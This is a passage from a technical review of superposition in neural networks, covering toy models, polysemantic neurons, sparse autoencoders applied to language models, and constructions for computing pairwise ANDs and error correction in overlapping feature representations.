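If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so each increase in capacity helps less than the last, and it can be better to spread capacity over many features. If k is below 3, each increase helps more than the last, and the best policy is to give each of the d most important features a whole dimension and drop the rest. If k is exactly 3, the benefit is constant, so sharing gains nothing.

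A feature that is active with probability p, and whose values when active are uniform on an interval centred on zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01, the kurtosis is 180. At this p, features with importance above a cut-off each get a whole dimension, those with importance between the cut-off and about a ninetieth of it share dimensions, and less important ones get none.

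The exact threshold applies only to neurons that square their input. The theory came after the effect it explained, but Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in networks it had not been derived for. When they trained networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, the changes were abrupt for common features and gradual for rare ones.

Their network had a different geometry, however, mixing all its partly represented features in one large block instead of in small groups. If real networks do the same, no rotation of the axes would leave each neuron with just a few meanings. The task is also a weaker example of computation in superposition, because the output is a single total and the individual squares don't have to be readable from it.

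### What should follow for real networks

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from the toy models that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks with sparse activity and no interference. Superposition should then increase as features become rarer. They cited four observations that fit: polysemantic neurons exist, they occur alongside clean neurons in the same layer, they become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer, and they are very common in the first MLP layer of language models. Because researchers had already made all four observations, they show that the toy model is compatible with real networks but were not a test it could have failed.

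Interference lets an attacker change one feature's output by slightly changing many others, and in the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Networks trained to resist attacks should therefore have less superposition, perform worse and perhaps be easier to interpret. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some blocks of neurons for each input.

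The theory assumes that features are linear directions, and one prediction based on this assumption was at real risk of failing. Researchers had trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello, and linear probes failed to recover which squares were black and which were white. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-models paper, suggested that the model might still represent the board linearly, using different features. Neel Nanda then found that it did, with directions for "my colour" and "opponent's colour", as he explains in a comment on Elhage and colleagues. This supports the linear representation hypothesis but doesn't show whether features outnumber dimensions.

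### Polysemantic neurons with width to spare

All four observations about real networks concerned polysemantic neurons. In November 2023, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that such neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They trained a similar autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features, gave it one feature at a time, and added a penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron.

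A feature tends to settle on the neuron that happens to represent it best at the start of training. With F features and d neurons, any two features have the same best neuron with probability 1/d. If their starting weights on that neuron have the same sign, they interfere, and one of them has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, each pushes the other's output below zero, the ReLU removes the error, and both can stay. There are about F²/2 pairs of features, and about half of those that share a best neuron have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about F²/(4d). For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and still four in a layer of 4,096. The experiments matched this formula across that range of widths.

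Sharing a neuron does no harm here because two features are never active together. If they were sometimes active together, training might separate them, so the formula may overstate the effect in real networks. In a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), the group found that noise in the neurons can also produce the effect, and they present this finding as an addition to the usual explanation.

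This result weakens the inference from neurons to superposition more than the earlier rotation example did, because the features themselves point in exactly opposite directions even though the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. Overlapping directions therefore do not prove that a network has run out of dimensions. Retraining from different random starting weights might help distinguish accidental overlap from overlap caused by a shortage of dimensions, since accidental pairings should change with the starting weights.

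Some apparent mixing may also come from words with several meanings. A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides, for example, may just be detecting the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neurons' responses to the same word used in different senses with their responses to different words that share a meaning. The responses consistently overlapped more for the same word, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

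### The proposed remedies

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition for safety reasons. If researchers could list every feature of a model, they might be able to show that no feature related to deception takes part in certain behaviours.

Elhage et al. proposed training models without superposition as one remedy. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations was enough to do this, but it raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because many of its features are extremely rare. Mixture-of-experts designs might reduce the increase by allowing more neurons with little extra compute. They also considered a hybrid approach of reducing superposition somewhat during training and untangling the rest afterwards.

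The remaining option was to leave the model alone and learn a sparse dictionary for it after training. "Toy Models of Superposition" called this finding an overcomplete basis, identified it as a sparse coding problem, and cited earlier work of that kind. This approach would not harm the model's performance, but nobody would know in advance how many features to look for. The computation would also be huge. The paper's example for a large language model was a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer it described.

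## Sparse autoencoders are applied to language models, 2022 to 2023

Most sparse coding methods solve a separate optimisation problem for every example, which is slow for billions of examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to estimate all of an example's coefficients in one step. This is less accurate but takes much less compute, and in 2023 two groups used SAEs to find many interpretable directions in language models.

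### How the algorithm works

Let a be an activation vector with d entries. The researcher first chooses the number of latents, m, which is usually larger than d. The encoder then computes a value for each latent:

c = ReLU(E(a − b₀) + b).

Each latent is therefore a read-off followed by a ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the dictionary directions g₁, …, gₘ:

a′ = b₀ + c₁g₁ + … + cₘgₘ.

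Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average of

|a − a′|² + λ(c₁ + … + cₘ).

The first part is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero. Latent values are never negative, so the penalty is the same sum of absolute values that basis pursuit minimises. The directions must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

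The penalty also makes the remaining values too small. Suppose one latent has to reproduce the value 2 and λ = 1. The loss is (2 − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = 1.5. (Later designs reduce this bias.)

Training does not determine λ or m, so the number of latents in a dictionary is the researchers' choice and doesn't measure how many features the model has.

### A test on invented features

In December 2022, three months after the toy models paper, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They tested the method on data with known features, which were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. They made each data point by adding up about five of these features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

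Sharkey and colleagues gave the autoencoder only the sums. To check whether it had found the original directions, they took each true direction, found the most similar dictionary direction, and averaged these similarities. The autoencoder recovered almost all the true directions when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3, even if the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen with a smaller λ, so they could not tell from reconstruction loss alone whether the method had worked. Researchers still use invented features to test SAEs, for example in *SynthSAEBench* (2026).

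The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for other signs of the right dictionary size. If a dictionary is too large, some latents should never activate, and two dictionaries that are both large enough should contain similar directions. These signs worked on the synthetic data but were inconclusive on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained dissimilar directions.

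The report offered "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. One of the three researchers later regretted giving this figure because many people had read too much into it. He or she also suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training. In early 2023 the group tried a much smaller model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and the results looked more like those on synthetic data. *Minor sparse coding update* gives a sample of the latents, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr" and several that still looked polysemantic.

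### Three neurons for "social security"

These tests could not show whether language models spread features over shared neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for such features directly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023). They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a small number of neurons, to search for more than 100 labelled features. They studied seven language models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

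One set of features consisted of 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that responded to the whole phrase but not to either word in another combination. Many neurons seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the summed activations of three neurons in the same layer separated it almost perfectly from everything else. All three responded to this phrase, while most of the other phrases that activated one of them did not activate all three.

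Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given point in a text. The features are therefore numerous and mutually exclusive. For example, ten such features can share two dimensions if their directions sit at equal angles around a circle. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.81, so a neuron that should respond to only one feature, with an output of 1, can compute

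ReLU(5.24 wᵢ · a − 4.24).

With a hundred features on the circle, the weight rises to about 507 and the constant falls to about −506. Superposition of this kind should therefore produce large input weights and large negative constants. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron. In all seven models, the product clearly set apart the early layers, where they expected the models to detect such phrases. This is an early case of a toy calculation matching a measurement on language models, although such weights could have other causes.

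Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text. Switching off a French-text neuron increased the prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

A probe that needs several neurons does not always indicate superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female football players. A model could represent it with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe using all three would then do much better than a probe using one, although none of them is polysemantic. The evidence from "social security" is stronger because each neuron that responded to that phrase also responded to unrelated phrases. But probes need labels, so researchers can use them to find only the features they thought to look for, and not to count the features in a layer.

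### Two dictionaries for language models

SAEs are trained without labels. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied them to two Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In October, Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer they had trained themselves.

| | Pythia models | One-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
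| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons, after ReLU |
| Width | 512 and 1,024 | 512 |
| Latents per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Training examples for the SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Shared | Separate |

To measure interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages on which a latent was active and asked it to describe the pattern. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activity. In the early layers, latents scored far higher than random directions, single dimensions of the residual stream, and components found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

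They also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to end a sentence about two people by naming the one who receives something. Changing the name it gave took fewer edits with latents than with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

The dictionaries lost a lot of information, though. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstruction, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In MLP layers, many latents never activated, sometimes leaving no more working latents than neurons. The study therefore could not reliably produce the large dictionaries that superposition seemed to call for in these layers.

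Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by resetting inactive latents during training so that these latents could learn to represent the examples the SAE reconstructed worst. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 were still inactive and another 292 almost never fired. Replacing the neurons' activations with this dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

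One of the researchers then rated a small sample of 162 latents and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median score, on a scale that went up to 14, was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that the rater could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. This is useful evidence because the SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, without any information about how they affected the model's predictions.

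They also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights. Its dictionary contained a very similar Arabic latent, with a correlation of 0.91. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, including one that responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did. These related latents had similar directions, probably because they had similar effects on the model's predictions. The toy models had mostly produced evenly spaced directions, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that the theory was missing something important.

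### What came from theory

The researchers in all three SAE studies gave superposition as their reason for looking for more directions than dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that it "motivates the search for a method that can identify those features". The method came from older work. Cunningham and colleagues called their task "equivalent to the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning" and cited Olshausen and Field, and Bricken and colleagues described theirs in almost the same way.

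The toy models came before these studies and influenced their aims. They also provided data for checking the method, and Bricken and colleagues discovered through such checks that the constant b₀ was necessary. The toy models gave no way to choose the number of latents, so both groups tried a range of sizes.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried training models without superposition, another remedy from the toy models paper. They gave up on this approach after finding that neurons were still polysemantic in models where usually only one neuron was active at a time.

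### Why use a weak encoder?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods but chose the SAE because it could handle billions of examples and because they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

The neurons in a model's next layer cannot run basis pursuit, but they work much like an SAE's encoder. If the encoder can read a feature from the activations, the model probably can too.

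The three directions used earlier to illustrate basis pursuit show how large the difference can be:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

If only one feature is active at a time, with any positive value, basis pursuit always recovers it exactly, but no SAE encoder can. To return every value of the third feature correctly, its latent would need an overall constant of zero and weights e with e · w₃ = 1. To stay at zero when one of the other features is active, it would also need e · w₁ ≤ 0 and e · w₂ ≤ 0. Then neither entry of e is positive, so e · w₃ cannot be positive and therefore cannot equal 1.

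The problem disappears if active features always have the value 1, since ReLU(5w₃ · a − 4) then gives the right answer for all three. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that a one-step encoder of this kind does worse than the best sparse solution, even where compressed sensing guarantees recovery.

Bricken and colleagues argue that some of this shortfall is desirable, because a model cannot use a feature that it cannot read. In practice, the encoder only roughly matches the model's ability to read features. A deep model could refine a feature over several layers, which a one-step encoder cannot imitate. In the one-layer transformer, the encoder can instead do more than the model, which has no further neurons to read the activations that the SAE decomposed. The encoder might also find a feature that the model could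 read but never does.

Bricken and colleagues raised this as a concern but did not show that a stronger method had found inaccessible features. Still, their argument about how networks compute influenced the choice of an interpretability tool, and it did so before there were theorems about what a layer can read and compute.

### Do interpretable latents prove superposition?

An SAE can have more interpretable latents than a layer has dimensions even when the layer has no more features than dimensions. Finding several thousand interpretable latents in a layer of 512 neurons therefore does not prove superposition, though superposition is a natural explanation.

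Suppose a model represents ten words and ten subjects with 20 perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, so there is no superposition. Every activation is the sum of one word direction and one subject direction. A dictionary with these 20 directions needs two latents with value 1 for each activation, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a separate direction for each of the 100 combinations needs only one latent, with value √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the larger dictionary has the lower training loss. Its latents would have clear meanings, such as "the word 'the' in a physics text", but there would be five times as many latents as features.

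In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. They accepted that the L1 penalty might have produced some of them, but they thought the model probably represented some combinations separately, such as "the" in physics text, because this allows sharper predictions than adding the effects of "the" and "physics".

Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the activations had dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

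Some of the structure may also come from the text instead of the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. These latents had a higher median automated score than the trained model's, mainly because many of them responded to a single token and were easy to describe. Human raters favoured the trained model's latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across several model sizes. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), however, found little similarity between the dictionaries of random and trained models, and noted that latents from random models tend to respond to simple features such as specific tokens.

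Success on invented features does not always carry over to other data either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four newer SAE designs on a different synthetic dataset. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were partly fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When the researchers used latents to change a model's behaviour, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

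## Computing every pairwise AND with few neurons, 2024

At the end of 2023, researchers had theories of how a layer could store overlapping features, and SAEs that seemed to find some of them, but no general account of how a layer could compute with such features. Neither of the two toy tasks from 2022, absolute values and a sum of squares, required a layer to combine overlapping features into new ones.

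In January 2024, Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob posted *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a lightly edited version of about four months of private notes. With Lawrence Chan, they expanded part of it into a paper that appeared in August. Their main task was universal AND, which means computing the AND of every pair of F features. They chose it because any Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is true, equals f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂), so it can be read from a layer if f₁, f₂ and their AND can all be read accurately.

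### A stricter standard for representing a feature

A common test of whether a network represents a feature is linear separability. A feature passes if some weighted sum of the activations is always higher on inputs with the feature than on inputs without it. Hänni and colleagues call this weak linear representation, because the two groups of inputs may lie arbitrarily close together. Their own standard, ε-linear representation, requires weights r (and a constant if needed) for which

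|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

on every permitted input x. If ε is 0.1, inputs with the feature give values between 0.9 and 1.1, and inputs without it give values between −0.1 and 0.1.

This gap lets the next layer use the feature. A neuron that adds two such read-offs and subtracts 1 computes their AND with an error below 2ε, since at worst the two errors add up and a ReLU never enlarges an error. (The error could still double with every layer, so the paper puts an error correction step between layers.)

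Separability gives no such guarantee. In Hänni and colleagues' counterexample, the activations are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The first feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the second when x₂ > 0. Each coordinate separates its feature perfectly, but points with the feature lie arbitrarily close to points without it. An accurate read-off for the AND would have to change abruptly between neighbouring points, which is impossible because a layer's output varies continuously with its input.

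They claim more than this, namely that no layer makes the AND even separable. For this example the claim is false. The smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both features are present, and

min(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)

takes only four ReLUs. A small change rescues the claim: let the first feature be present at x₁ = 0 as well, and leave the second as it was. The case for demanding accuracy doesn't depend on this detail, because even in the original example no layer gets the error below ½.

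Some error is available for free. Without any neurons, the weighted sum ½(f₁ + f₂) − ¼ is off by exactly ¼ in all four cases. No other weighted sum L does better, even with a constant, because

L(1, 1) + L(0, 0) = L(1, 0) + L(0, 1),

while the correct answers add up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The four errors must therefore total at least 1.

An error of ¼ is too large for most purposes. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives the example of (f₁ AND f₂) + (f₃ AND f₄), whose best linear approximation is ½(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ − 1). This equals ½ both when only features 1 and 2 are active and when only features 1 and 3 are active, although the correct values are 1 and 0. The approximation loses all information about which features are paired, so neurons are needed to bring ε well below ¼.

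### Neurons that share the work

With one neuron per pair, a thousand features need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Every possible connection exists with probability p and has weight 1, and every neuron has the constant −1. A neuron therefore outputs

ReLU(number of its features that are active − 1).

Each neuron stays at zero until at least two of the features connected to it are active, and its output doesn't reveal which ones. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, only the few that happen to connect to enough other active features fire.

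For example, with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, an average of 1,000 neurons connect to any given feature, 100 to any given pair, 10 to any three features and 1 to any four. Suppose only features 1, 2 and 3 are active.

For the pair (1, 2), about 90 of the 100 neurons output 1. The other ten also connect to feature 3 and output 2, so the average is 1.1. In the pair (1, 4), only feature 1 is active, so each neuron outputs 1 for every connection it has to feature 2 or 3. About ten of the pair's neurons connect to feature 2 and about ten to feature 3, so the average is 20/100 = 0.2. For the pair (4, 5), a neuron fires only if it connects to at least two of the three active features. About three in a hundred do, so the average is 0.03.

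With only two active features in total, the errors are smaller:

| Members of the pair that are active | Two features active in total | Three features active in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| One | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The layer has a fiftieth of the neurons that the one-per-pair design needs.

The table gives typical values, but ε has to cover the worst case. Among the about 500 million ways to choose a pair and a third feature, some will have far more than ten of the pair's neurons connected to the third feature. By a rough estimate, the largest share is about a third of the pair's neurons. With three features active, the worst error for a half-active pair is then between 0.5 and 0.6, which is more than the ¼ achievable without any neurons. On most inputs the layer is still much more accurate than the linear estimate. Its output for an active pair is also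 never below 1, so a cut-off at 0.8 would probably classify every pair correctly.

One could object that this isn't superposition, because each neuron computes a definite function, whether at least two features in its subset are active, and the layer could be described neuron by neuron. That description is even shorter, with about a million connections in the example, compared with about 50 million entries for a list of the neurons for every pair. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* accepts this objection when a neuron's features form a natural family, for instance if any two of them together meant that a picture showed a dog. If the subsets are arbitrary and later layers read off particular pairs, the ANDs seem to be better units for describing the layer.

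### How the width grows

For the general proof, Hänni and colleagues fix the sparsity limit s and set

p = (log F)²/√d.

About dp² = (log F)⁴ neurons then connect to both features in each pair. The size of this group grows slowly with F, which keeps its random variation small for all pairs at once. A share p of each group also connects to any given third feature, and that share shrinks as the layer gets wider.

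If one or both members of a pair are active, the other active features cause an error of at most about

s²(log F)²/√d.

If neither is active, the bound is s³(log F)⁴/d, which is smaller in a wide layer. For fixed s, a width proportional to (log F)⁴/ε² would therefore be enough. The theorem uses a looser bound on the error and gives (log F)⁸/ε². Both widths are polylogarithmic, meaning they grow like a power of log F, so for large enough F they are far smaller than F, let alone the number of pairs.

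At realistic sizes the stated bound is very weak. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂F)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. There are 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so this looks like a saving of a factor of twenty, but one still has to divide by ε². For ε = 0.1 the result is 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as one per pair. (The theorem leaves constants open, including the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the figure is about 1.3 × 10¹¹, which is still a quarter of the number of pairs.)

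Most of this weakness comes from the formula rather than the construction. The powers of log F appear because p was chosen to make the proof easy. If p is chosen based on s and ε alone, the necessary width grows only in proportion to log F. For a million features with at most three active, a standard bound on random fluctuations shows that p = 0.025 and ten million neurons keep every error at or below 0.1. This is 50,000 times fewer neurons than one per pair.

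*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* reports that interference was high in rough calculations and experiments with layers only a few hundred neurons wide. Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob did not claim that their own weights were optimal, and they hoped that real networks learn similar algorithms with better constants.

### Inputs that already overlap

So far the layer has received every feature as a separate number. If the features arrive in superposition, a neuron can add up read-offs of its features instead of the features themselves. This takes no extra layer, since a sum of read-offs is also a weighted sum of the activations. But every read-off contains interference, and each neuron adds up about pF read-offs, nearly all for inactive features.

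Suppose the feature directions are random, and the input dimension and the number of neurons are both d. One active feature then adds an error of about 1/√d, with a random sign, to the read-off of each inactive feature. Over pF read-offs, these errors add up to about √(pF/d), and neurons start to misfire when this total approaches 1. Ignoring logarithms, p is about 1/√d, so the limit is F = d^(3/2), which means the layer needs about F^(2/3) neurons.

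The abstract of the August paper gives this figure, but its Theorem 2 gives √F/ε² (again up to powers of log F). For a million features, that means 1,000 neurons instead of 10,000, ignoring logarithms and ε. Hänni and colleagues attribute the smaller number to careful tracking of the errors, but their proof sketch omits that calculation.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because both are upper bounds. Theorem 2 also allows a free choice of feature directions, which makes the problem easier. The random connections from the previous construction can serve as the directions, so that each feature's direction has a 1 for every neuron it should reach and a 0 elsewhere. Each neuron's input is then already the sum of the features connected to it. The layer only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU, and a polylogarithmic width is enough again. The feature directions in a trained network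 are not guaranteed to be this convenient, so the calculation for random directions is more informative.

Neurons that square their input avoid the accumulation of interference altogether. For values of 0 and 1, an AND is a product, and

f₁f₂ = ¼[(f₁ + f₂)² − (f₁ − f₂)²].

If the input has r dimensions, r² squaring neurons are enough to compute the product of any two read-offs as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. For nearly perpendicular directions, r only has to grow in proportion to log F, so the number of neurons grows like (log F)². *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* lists the apparent advantage of squaring over ReLU as an open problem. The August paper went a long way towards solving it with a result about untrained layers.

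### Random layers already contain the ANDs

In Theorem 3, Hänni and colleagues draw every weight of a layer independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and set all the constants to zero, roughly as in an untrained network. They show that, with very high probability, every pairwise AND can be read to within an error of ε once the width is about 1/ε², up to powers of log F.

The read-off for features 1 and 2 adds the outputs of neurons on which the two features' weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of neurons on which the signs differ, and rescales the result. If feature 1 is inactive, its weight doesn't affect a neuron's output, so each output is equally likely to be added or subtracted, and the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so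 the group of neurons with matching signs has higher outputs.

With standard normal weights and no other active features, the average output is 0.80 in the group with equal signs and 0.33 in the group with opposite signs. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with two active features, the rescaled read-off has a typical error of about 0.04 for every pair, compared with 0.1 for half-active pairs in the sparse layer of the same width.

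The right scale for this read-off depends on how many features are active. A read-off scaled to return 1 when only the pair is active returns about 0.72 when a third feature is also active. The detailed version of the theorem, in an appendix, therefore assumes that all input vectors have about the same length. If they don't, two additional layers can equalise their lengths.

The appendix also covers inputs in superposition. With random directions, the error is about s/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so for a fixed s the layer needs far fewer than F^(2/3) or even √F neurons. Inactive features cause no problem here because the layer applies random weights directly to the incoming activations and never adds up the features' read-offs. The larger widths come from the sparse construction and aren't required for universal AND itself.

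Newgas (2025) found something similar in *Compressed Computation*. He trained small networks on universal AND with separate inputs, then froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-offs, which followed much the same pattern as before. Mathematicians had proved related results about random layers in 2008, but for cases with fewer features than dimensions.

The theorem weakens the evidence from linear probes. Suppose a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a text is both French and about law. This may be true of almost any wide layer that receives the two features separately, trained or not. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that training produced the combination, or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains why probes had recovered XORs of seemingly arbitrary features from language models, and they warn that SAEs might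 likewise find features that a model never uses. Bricken and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own SAE in 2023, and the theorem gave a specific reason to expect many such features.

It also makes the word "compute" harder to define. If a random layer makes all 499,500 ANDs readable, it seems odd to credit the network with 499,500 computations. Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob had already suspected in January that such circuits might exist by default, so that a network would mainly have to learn which ones to read. They define a feature as computed once a weighted sum can recover it, because a following layer would read it that way, but they admit they have no very strong argument for this definition.

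### What the theorems leave out

These results all apply to Boolean features, which are either present or absent. Many properties come in degrees, and *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* acknowledges that most computation in real networks may be continuous. This computation may also have a mathematical structure that a list of ANDs would obscure, as in networks that learn modular addition by multiplying complex numbers.

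The sparse construction also depends heavily on the limit s. In the example with p = 0.1, having ten active features instead of three would raise the average read-off of a half-active pair to 0.9, although the correct value is 0. A wider layer with a smaller p could fix this, but the proof's bound on the required width grows with the fourth power of s. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

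None of the theorems shows that training would lead a network to use these ANDs. There is some reason to doubt it, because the usual squared error can be larger for many small mistakes than for one large one. In the earlier layer with 10,000 neurons, when two features are active, one AND should be 1 and the other 499,499 should be 0. A network that always outputs 0 has a total squared error of 1. The shared layer, with the simple averages as read-offs, has a total of about 120, nearly all of it from tiny errors on inactive pairs, yet only its output identifies the active pair. Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob concluded that squared error allows much less superposition than a limit on the largest error.

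"Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition" lists training small networks on universal AND as future work, so the theory came before most of the experiments that could test it.

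## Deep circuits, error correction and lower bounds, 2024 to 2026

A universal AND layer performs one step of computation on overlapping features. Longer computations need many layers, and in the worst case the read-off error doubles with each one. An error of 0.01 could reach 0.64 after six layers, too large to tell a 0 from a 1. Errors of opposite sign often cancel, but nothing in an AND layer reliably reduces the error.

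One option is to compute the whole circuit in a single network layer. A Boolean circuit consists of simple logical operations, called gates, arranged in layers. If every gate has two inputs, an output after L layers depends on at most 2ᴸ features and equals a weighted sum of ANDs of subsets of them. Hänni and colleagues extended their construction to ANDs of n features by having each neuron subtract n − 1 instead of 1. However, the width grows exponentially with L, and a ten-layer circuit can require ANDs of 1,024 features. For deeper circuits, they therefore used deep networks and corrected errors at intermediate layers.

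### Cleaning up between layers

An error correction layer takes features with a lot of interference and returns the same features with less, without doing any logic on them. It first reads off every feature, then writes each one to its own random set of about √(d/s) neurons, adding +1 to some of them and −1 to others. Finally, it rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

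Without read-off errors, every neuron would already hold a whole number, because it would add up only +1s and −1s from active features. The errors shift this value slightly, and rounding undoes the shift if it is below ⅓. ReLUs can do the rounding. For example,

3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔)

is 0 for x up to ⅓ and 1 for x from ⅔. The full staircase from −2 to 2 takes eight ReLUs per neuron.

For example, a layer might have a million neurons and two million features, of which at most four are active at once. Each feature writes to about 500 neurons, and each neuron receives from about 1,000 features. If the read-offs have random errors of about 0.005, these add up to about 0.16 in each neuron, and rounding usually removes them. Most of the remaining error comes from neurons that features share. An inactive feature shares about one neuron with the four active features, which shifts its read-off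 by 1/500. The layer therefore reduces the typical error from 0.005 to between 0.002 and 0.003.

The same reasoning limits the number of features, F. Each neuron receives input from about F/√(sd) features, and random errors of size ε add up to ε times the square root of that number. With many more features than neurons, ε cannot be much below 1/√d. For a fixed s, the total error is about √F/d^(3/4), which stays small only while F is below about d^1.5.

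Hänni and colleagues obtain their main result on deep circuits by alternating AND layers with error correction layers. A network with 2L layers and a width of about F^(2/3)·s², up to powers of log F, can emulate a circuit with L layers of F gates each, provided that at most s gates output 1 in any layer. So for a fixed s, width d is enough for about d^1.5 gates per layer. L can be any polynomial in F, and the guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

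The hidden factors matter at realistic sizes. In the example with a million neurons, d^1.5 is a billion. But with only fifty million features, read-off errors as small as 0.002 would add up to about 0.32, and rounding would give the wrong value in more than a quarter of the neurons.

The proof is also incomplete. The paper works out the error correction layer in an appendix but only briefly sketches the proof of the theorem on deep circuits. The proof for the AND layers relies on splitting any circuit into pieces in which no feature feeds too many gates, and the paper mentions an inductive argument for this without giving it. The exponent 1.5 agrees with the calculation above, but the paper does not write out a derivation of the factor s².

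If trained networks correct errors in a similar way, later layers should partly remove small disturbances to the activations. Researchers have since tested this prediction in language models.

### Counting the possible tasks

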